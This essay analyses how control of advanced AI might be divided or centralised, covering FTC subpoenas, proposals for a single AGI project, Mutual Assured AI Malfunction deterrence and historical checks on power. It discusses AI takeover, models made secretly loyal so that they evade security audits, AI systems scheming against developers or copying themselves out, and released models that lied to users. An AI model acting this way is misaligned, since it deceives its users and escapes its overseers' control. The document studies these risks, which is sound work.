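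The Federal Trade Commission has legal power over the companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

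The commission is relying on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. This authority could expose a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, and it is harder for a company to make itself look good in sworn testimony than in its own safety report. But the law was written to protect consumers, and it is poorly suited to finding out whether an executive has exclusive access to an unreleased model.

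The president can also now dismiss the agency's commissioners at will, so a company that defies him may face an investigator who answers to him. The inquiry covers both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's inclusion suggests more than retaliation for the dispute, since it made a deal with the Pentagon. Still, an agency the president controls cannot easily hold companies to account while leaving them free to resist him. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators are better placed to do both because he cannot dismiss them.

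### What a working check would look like

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has shown that a large AI company will sometimes accept heavy losses to keep limits on how its AI is used, but not that this prevents the government from using AI in the ways the company prohibits. Good evidence would be an audit by Congress or an inspector general finding that the Pentagon had not obtained AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons from another supplier after Anthropic refused. The evidence would be stronger if several competitors kept the same limits in their own contracts and the government continued to buy from them.

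The rehearing could change what a company risks by refusing. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a company that openly insists on limits could lose the contract but could not be blacklisted for it under the 2018 law. If the majority's reading survives and other suppliers quietly drop limits they used to defend, the threat will have worked without Hegseth having to repeat it.

The best evidence on the companies' side would be a case in which oversight held even though it hurt the company or its chief executive. For example, an embedded evaluator might publish a finding that a company wanted to suppress, and the company might delay a profitable release because of it. Or a board might deny its chief executive access to a model and still be in office a year later. The evaluators' agreements are only weeks old, and OpenAI's board lost the one public confrontation of this kind so far.

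## The case for a single leading project

An AI company that delays a release because an evaluator found a problem may lose customers to competitors that carry on. This is one reason some people want a centralised project. Many of them worry less about coups than about AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control from people. If takeover is a serious possibility, having one developer that can stop without falling behind competitors may matter more than having several that can check one another.

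### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known argument for a government project is *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might stay private and work as contractors, as Boeing does. He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but also argued that a government project was the only sane option.

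In his view, security alone made the project necessary. He thought a private company probably couldn't protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. A government could vet and monitor the researchers, limit their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report that similarly found that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, but adds that a national project wouldn't be easy to secure either.

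A single project could also pause more easily. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and tests suggest that the next model might escape its developers' control. One project could use three months of that lead to investigate. Five companies would have to stop together, and each would fear that another was still training. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could solve this problem, because he expected the situation to change every week during the crucial year.

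He also thought a government project would make a coup less likely. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) might be able to overthrow the government, and AI companies' special governance structures had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The checks on government, such as courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, have lasted for centuries. He pointed out that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own.

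This is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case. Superintelligence might be able to arrest opponents or run ministries, which nuclear weapons cannot do, and it could replace many people, including the generals his argument relies on.

His forecast still has time to come true. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are separate companies, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation, and that his framing of AI as a national security contest is itself dangerous.

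### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A more general argument for limiting the number of developers draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or both helpful and harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

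Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output.

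The danger from a destructive technology depends heavily on how many people can use it. If ten million people could each make a civilisation-ending weapon, and only one in a million of them wanted to use it, there would still be about ten attackers. Bostrom's main remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He also favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an idea close to Buterin's d/acc. But he qualifies the argument for surveillance and global governance. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as writing that its strength is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true.

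An American AI project would not provide global governance by itself. It would keep other countries from developing a civilization-destroying technology (a "black ball") only if the United States used its lead to stop them. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to enforce limits on other countries' superintelligence. But a country that could enforce such limits on every other country would have a decisive lead, which a balance of power is meant to prevent.

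Someone can also accept the hypothesis without wanting a state monopoly. Bostrom himself proposed, in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, leaving AGI to companies under rules set by a government.

### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson described as a rough research note. They defined centralising as merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They treated "Western" as roughly the same as "American" because they expected no other Western country to have a plausible AGI developer in time.

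A single project would end the race among Western companies, but teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might restrain separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might merge its own developers or try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. It would also be hard to stop the project at the crucial moment if politicians had set it up to beat China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a country whose main goal is to get AGI first has a reason to avoid any rule that slows its own work. This creates a tension in Aschenbrenner's proposal, because he wanted the project both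 to win the race and to be ready to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more resources for securing them. It would also be a more tempting target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. If the government greatly increased funding, the project could have more staff to monitor than the separate labs combined. One of the authors later gave the example of three labs with 100 staff each being replaced by a project with 1,000. Hadshar and Davidson thought centralising was more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

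They were most confident that centralising would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's misconduct. With less pressure to sell good AI cheaply, the project would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than several would, since there is only one president. Rules could limit its power, such as bans on political lobbying or investing in media companies, but the project could drop such rules more easily than a company could escape its competitors.

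Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it was "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They thought how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects.

They also rejected the claim that centralisation is inevitable and that people should therefore concentrate on doing it well. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also stop one developer from pulling too far ahead by requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

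### Replies from people who fear AI takeover

Commenters on the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, objected that this verdict depends on the assumption that an AI takeover is unlikely. Hadshar and Davidson had put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. They had not modelled the trade-off between this risk and the risk of dictatorship.

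One commenter applied Bostrom's urn analogy to AGI, treating each attempt to build it as a draw that might produce a misaligned system. If destroying or controlling humanity is easier than protecting it, one bad draw could outweigh several good ones. With a 5% risk per draw, five independent draws carry a 23% risk of at least one bad one. Merging five companies into a single project would reduce the number of draws only if the project used its freedom from competition to train fewer dangerous models, since it could still train five in succession.

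One of the authors replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could share a reliable method of alignment, which means making AI pursue the intended goals, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to scheme against people. The author compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. If every project independently has that 40% chance, the results look like this:

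| Number of projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Having five projects instead of one is far better if a single safe project can protect everyone, but far worse if a single unsafe project can ruin everyone. The author expected a safe project's protection to matter more than an unsafe project's harm for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Real projects use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of projects probably matters less than this comparison suggests.

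The same commenter made a similar argument about theft. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights. If there are three projects and the attacker has to divide its effort, the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. Each project would have to cut its risk to about 21% to keep the overall risk at 50%. The 50% and 33% figures are invented, and the other calculations depend on the three attempts being independent.

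One author replied that several projects need only be secure enough, and expected that the US government could bring two to five of them to level four, or perhaps five, of the five-level security scale. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it could.

Other commenters argued that a single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would need convincing, and would probably be much slower. Someone worried about takeover might welcome the delay. The author was less keen on delay caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy would also make safety work less competent.

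By the time the discussion resumed in 2025, several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and customers had kept using them. The author had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. This position is more useful than a verdict for or against centralising, because two projects might provide an outside check while leaving only two groups to persuade if a pause became necessary.

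### How a single project could make a coup easier

Davidson's later paper on AI-enabled coups, published by Forethought in 2025, explains the danger of concentrated power in more detail. In one scenario, the US government centralises frontier AI in "Project Prometheus". Because the director fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has obedient AI researchers make the army's drones and tanks secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders robots to surround the White House.

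In this scenario, security tests miss the AI's secret loyalty because nobody outside the project understands AI as well as the people inside it. If the project audited itself, the AI doing the audit might have the same loyalty. With several comparable projects, outsiders could use one project's AI to monitor another's in the most sensitive settings.

Access to the best models would also narrow, because the project would have no competitors forcing it to sell them. One commenter on the 2024 comparison doubted this, since a monopolist could charge very high prices and would want the revenue. A co-author replied that the project could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the best for itself.

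Finally, a single project would make every agency dependent on one supplier. One hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect the army, the intelligence services and the courts at once. Governments could no longer buy weapons whose AI came from different projects, or give key-holders independent AI advisers, so centralising would weaken some of the best safeguards within a state.

Forethought concedes that centralising could reduce racing, allow more spending on safety, and make model weights harder to steal, even for AI systems trying to copy themselves out. It advises governments to avoid centralising unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. This is firmer advice than Hadshar and Davidson gave in 2024, but someone who thinks AI takeover is likely could still follow it and support centralising.

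### Building checks into the project

A government that centralises anyway could try to make the project resistant to coups. Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it, and prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation. Under its plan, several organisations would sell access to the project's models, and no official could decide too much alone. Belfield also wants allies involved, and warns that someone could misuse a purely national project to undermine democracy. Forethought expects its Intelsat for AGI to carry significantly less catastrophic risk than a purely American project.

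The most interesting design confines the project to safety testing and pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The project would share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would preserve competition among sellers and give many more people access to good AI. But the companies would depend on the project to keep supplying them, and a secret loyalty trained into a model during pre-training might survive in all their products. The project would also need advanced AI to do its research, so its leaders could still have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

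Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes in detail how a centralised project could be governed. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority. One possible model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party.

The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, before and after pre-training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that researchers can make watertight safety cases for very advanced models in time, so expects pauses to be necessary.

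Any employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage but have no say in what to do about it, so that its estimates would be less likely to reflect what the project's leaders wanted to hear.

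These measures would help much more against takeover than against a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the risks of concentrated power outside the proposal's scope and limits the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. A model that obeyed the president perfectly could pass every safety test. The president would probably appoint the board's members and, after Trump v. Slaughter, could probably dismiss them. Even if dismissals left the board unable to approve new models, the president could still misuse one it had already approved.

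Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and said they had seen no convincing plan. Internal auditors and risk teams don't solve this problem, because the project's leaders could lock them out. Allies who held part of the key to the weights would be harder to ignore. A second project, even one slightly behind, would also be harder to ignore if its staff could test the first project's models with AI of similar ability.

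### What would settle the matter

The choice depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is compared with a human seizure of power. Suppose both would be equally bad and a single project would halve the risk of AI takeover. If that risk is 10%, centralising lowers it by five percentage points and is worthwhile only if it adds less than five points to the risk of a human seizure of power. If the risk of AI takeover is 50%, centralising lowers it by 25 points and could be worthwhile even if it made a human seizure of power much more likely. People also disagree about whether the two outcomes are equally bad. One commenter would rather have almost any human group in control than lose control to AI, while one author replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

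Experiments could narrow the disagreement. The case for a single project that could pause would be much stronger if ordinary training repeatedly produced models that schemed against their developers, and the remedies worked less well as models became more capable. The case for several projects would be stronger if auditors with weaker AI kept missing secret loyalties that a test team had planted, while auditors with equally capable AI found them.

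The security argument for a single project is easier to test. A team with the skills of a major intelligence agency could try to steal model weights from a government-run site and from each leading company, after the government had helped the companies protect them. If the least secure company resisted theft as well as the government site did, the security argument, which Aschenbrenner thought sufficient by itself, would fail. If only the government site resisted, keeping several projects would probably let a rival state copy their models, and a single project with shared control might then protect better against domination.

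## Deterrence between rival states

A single American project with a long lead would alarm China, which might act against it before it was finished. Some strategists think this kind of reaction could protect the world without any agreement to share control, because no great power could gain a decisive lead if the others could wreck its most dangerous AI projects.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

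Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If the United States tried to build superintelligence, losing control of the system would endanger China along with everyone else, while keeping control might let the United States disarm China. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

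They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

States would threaten sabotage. They would begin by spying on the rival's project, then secretly degrade its training, then openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons. If that failed, they might bomb the data centres, and in dire circumstances they might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

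Hendrycks and his co-authors find the threat credible because data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. The authors therefore reject a national superintelligence project in the American desert, which rivals could easily watch by satellite and attack before it succeeded.

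This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should work to keep it stable. States should tell one another what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary commercial service. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is not supposed to last for decades, but it would give governments time to develop better ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

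### Where the nuclear comparison fails

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A step in AI research, which may be invisible |
| When the response must come | It can come after the attack | It must come before the rival succeeds |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Mainly its AI project, which it can rebuild |

The trigger is hard to see because a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, with few outward signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM relies on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues at the think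 tank RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid, whereas a laboratory that lets AI do 90% of its research may look much the same from outside as one that lets it do 60%.

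*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster race would make this worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a quick and transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He would rather have states threaten rivals that breach agreed safety standards. That would give states a clearer threshold, but it requires the kind of agreement that MAIM was meant to do without.

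Timing is also a problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Even then, a government would have to detect the recursion, agree on what it meant and decide to attack. Mazarr points out that a state that finished first could prevent the attack.

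The weakest part of the comparison is the cost of defying the threat. The RAND critics argued that a state that halts its project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. Suppose success is worth V to a state, a rival will sabotage the project with probability q, and sabotage costs the state C on top of losing the project. Carrying on is better than giving up as long as

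q < V / (V + C).

If V is 100 and C is 10, the state should carry on unless sabotage is more than 91% likely. If the punishment is a nuclear war and C is 10,000, a 1% chance of war is enough to deter the state. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage is almost certain to work, while even a small chance of nuclear war can be enough. A state can also try again after being sabotaged. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one of five escapes is 41%.

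Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should judge MAIM as a form of pre-emption, closer to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never learns who attacked. They say a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. They also argue that many of the dangers critics blame on MAIM come from the AI race itself.

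This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but it makes MAIM less reassuring. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, while pre-emption may require repeated attacks, any of which could start a war. Mazarr adds that the Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM adopts striking first as a policy. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

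According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence would probably slow AI development on both sides without stopping it permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Protecting data centres instead

Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing in AI, watch the other closely, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the AI race.

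These plans contradict MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Karl Mueller explains in his chapter of the 2025 collection that a state can discourage an attack by protecting its AI, or reassure its rivals by leaving it exposed, but it can't fully do both. Which is better depends on how suddenly AI could give one state a decisive lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, none of which would let a country dominate the rest. If he is wrong, well-protected data centres would make it harder to stop the country that pulls ahead.

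Mueller also warns that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, since this could frighten a rival into attacking. China might not want to attack, because it could let American companies do the pioneering work, copy it and concentrate on using it better.

### The Manhattan Trap

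In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

On these assumptions, a rival about to fall under American power has good reason to attack first. It is unlikely to miss the danger, because a rival that didn't understand what superintelligence can do would not be racing to build it. The United States could not hide its project either, because the data centres are too big. The rival might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason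 to bomb the project.

An AI system that could defeat a great power's army could also, if it escaped control, defeat the country that built it. Only very fast progress would produce a decisive advantage, since rivals could match slower progress, and fast progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

Their final argument is that the few people who controlled the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country as well as over foreign armies. The United States could therefore win a race meant to protect democracy from China and still lose its own democracy.

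Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their example uses these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. So the more dangerous both sides think a race is, the less trust they need, and inspections can be far from perfect.

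The argument depends on a lone winner gaining little. If winning alone were worth 12, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning should worry anyone who wants to race to protect national survival or democracy. It is less likely to persuade a leader who wants personal power, because the concentration of power at home that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger would be part of what that leader wants.

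They are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could see and distinguish from ordinary uses of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so widely used that thorough inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware.

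### A shared authority that states could switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with international control. A new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few closely monitored sites, develop AI there, and let member states use it for approved purposes. The body is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries of recent wartime enemies under a common authority in 1952.

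If a state broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Member states could also stop the organisation. A large enough minority, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing sites remotely, and a minority could also vote for a pause in AI development. As a last resort, a state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities. Ideally, rivals such as China would hold these kill switches too, whereas in MacAskill's plan they would belong to allies.

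The case for going beyond MAIM is that states with equally good AI would still compete over how ruthlessly they used it. A government that kept people in charge of its army, factories and ministries might fall behind one that automated them. A common authority could relieve the pressure to automate by monitoring how every member used AI and sharing the technologies it produced.

In an organisation of 20 states, any six could shut down the sites. This low threshold would make it hard for a majority to shield a dangerous project, but six hostile governments could also threaten to shut down everyone else's AI unless their demands were met.

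The organisation might also lose track of dangerous AI as software improves. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a task by a factor of ten each year, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years. The organisation could lower its limit on outside research, but it would then have to police many more sites.

Getting the United States and China to join would be harder still. Under the strategy, countries such as France and Britain would announce in advance that they will respond to dangerous AI development outside a common framework, starting with mild measures and escalating to missile strikes if nothing else works. Threatening to bomb an ally's data centres could start the kind of war the organisation is supposed to prevent.

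### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state

MAIM and the case for racing both depend on the assumption that superintelligence could give its owner power over a nuclear-armed state. In another chapter of the 2025 collection, the political scientist James Fearon calls this unlikely. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its arsenal makes an invasion too dangerous. To disarm such a state, an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and could never rehearse the whole operation. The threatened state could also add decoys, hide its weapons better or find other ways to deliver them.

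If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could fall far behind in AI and still keep its independence. If its leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to bomb a rival's data centres.

Amodei is less confident. He worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. Fearon considers mass persuasion on that scale fanciful, but admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

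Fearon's case is strongest against a sudden military strike, which has to overcome physical obstacles that a defender can multiply. It is weaker against slow subversion, since no sensible government would launch missiles over the possibility that foreign AI had swayed an election. It also gives little reassurance to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally.

### Repression in a balanced world

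Even a perfectly stable balance could leave each power free to repress its own people, which Amodei compares to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens would have no powerful AI of their own, so they would find such governments very hard to overthrow.

MAIM gives foreign governments little reason to help people whose own government uses AI against them. A system that tracks dissidents in Beijing doesn't threaten the survival of the United States, so it would not provoke sabotage. Inspections might not reveal it either. To protect commercial and military secrets, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest AI inspectors that might report only whether a site is creating dangerous new models. A data centre that used an existing model to read everyone's messages could pass such an inspection.

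Deterrence could also give leaders new excuses for repression. A government that expects foreign sabotage can hide its AI projects from the legislature, spy on its researchers and treat critics as enemy agents. But if deterrence prevented war, leaders would lose a common reason for claiming emergency powers, and slower AI development would keep them dependent on human soldiers and officials for longer. Citizens would benefit from that delay only if they used it to strengthen the checks on their own government.

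Amodei wants an international taboo against the worst abuses, and would treat some large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. A taboo might restrain governments that care about their reputation or depend on foreign trade. But other countries could not safely use force to enforce it against a nuclear power. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect the Kim family's rule as well as the country's borders, and a balance of power in AI could give many more governments the same protection, however they treat their citizens.

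## How well divided power has held in the past

Every plan for dividing control of AI relies on people to use their share of power against anyone trying to take the rest. Legislators, judges, soldiers and allied governments have often had the chance to do this, and have done it much more reliably in some circumstances than in others.

### Legislatures and courts

Madison expected officeholders to defend their own branch of government, but Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that American politicians mostly defend their party. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes their article as a challenge to an orthodoxy that schoolchildren can recite.

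Levinson and Pildes base their argument on politicians' incentives. A senator's career depends on voters who judge him largely by his party, so a senator from the president's party benefits when the president succeeds and suffers when a hearing embarrasses the president. They therefore expect Congress to check a president when the other party controls at least one chamber, and to do much less when the president's party controls both. Some members of Congress invoke a duty to restrain the executive only when the other party holds the presidency. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls them "situational constitutionalists" and treats their behaviour as a breakdown of the separation of powers.

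Party loyalty doesn't always stop legislators from checking a president. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt, who had just won a landslide, asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that had been striking down his programme. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet it killed the bill by 70 votes to 20. But many Democrats then were conservative southerners who disagreed with Roosevelt on many issues. Pildes (2010), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, argued that the parties in Congress had since become much more uniform and that the gap between them was the widest since the late nineteenth century. A revolt like that of 1937 is less likely in such a Congress. Wald (2007), a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, thought Congress had let its own workings decay so badly that it couldn't stand up to an overbearing executive even if it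 wanted to.

The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum extends the argument to every form of government and names the voting system as another cause, according to Election Law Blog. An electoral system that usually gives one party a majority makes it easy for that party to control all the bodies that should check one another. One remedy is to give the opposition powers of its own. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a parliamentary inquiry. The same reasoning supports giving some of the keys to military AI to people the opposition chooses, since seven key-holders from three branches of government may all belong to one party.

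Courts can stop a president when Congress does not. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He told Congress it could overrule him, but Congress, which his party controlled, passed no law either way. The steel companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, because no statute authorised the seizure. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

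Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices. Truman had appointed four, and two of those voted against him. They could do so without risking their jobs because a president cannot dismiss a judge. After Trump v. Slaughter, few other federal officials have comparable protection.

However, Truman was an easy president to stop. He had already announced that he would not run again, and he accepted the Court's authority. The justices could not have forced him to obey. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted with the majority, warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

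*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) examines sustained declines in democracy across countries since 1900, whatever their cause. These include executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his office one after another. Most democracies avoided such a decline, but once one had begun, only about one democracy in five escaped breakdown. The paper counts 59 declines since 1993 and 36 breakdowns. Democracies in which courts strongly constrained the executive held up better, although a court may look strong because nobody has yet tried hard to weaken it.

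*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Marina Nord and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for hope. It found 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which a decline soon turned into a recovery. These made up 52% of all declines, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. The two findings are compatible, because a country can recover after its democracy has broken down, and the paper also included countries that were not democracies to begin with. Formal checks often fail to stop a determined leader, but voters, protesters and rival politicians often undo the damage later. They would be much less likely to succeed against a leader whom AI could keep in power indefinitely.

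### Rival armed forces

Many rulers have not trusted laws to protect them from their own armies, so they have counterbalanced the army with other armed forces. These are usually presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced.

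The two plausible explanations were that plotters find it harder to coordinate several forces than one, and that soldiers outside the army have more reason to fight back. De Bruin's evidence mainly supports the second. Members of a presidential guard may lose their pay and status if the army takes over, so some of them resist. Their resistance matters because a coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect one another to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* observes that plotters who have coordinated widely enough in advance may not need to move any troops and can simply announce that they are in charge.

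This finding is a problem for plans to divide AI weapons among several commands. Separating the forces seems to protect less than the separate interests of the people in each force. Two drone fleets under different headquarters would lack this protection if machines did all the work and neither headquarters had anything to lose.

De Bruin (2020) found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that counterbalancing can also provoke new coup attempts by causing resentment within the regular army. Her book uses data on security forces in 100 countries, according to New Books Network. An earlier paper of hers, as summarised by Hamilton College, concluded that counterbalancing frequently backfires in this way but makes any coup attempt significantly less likely to succeed.

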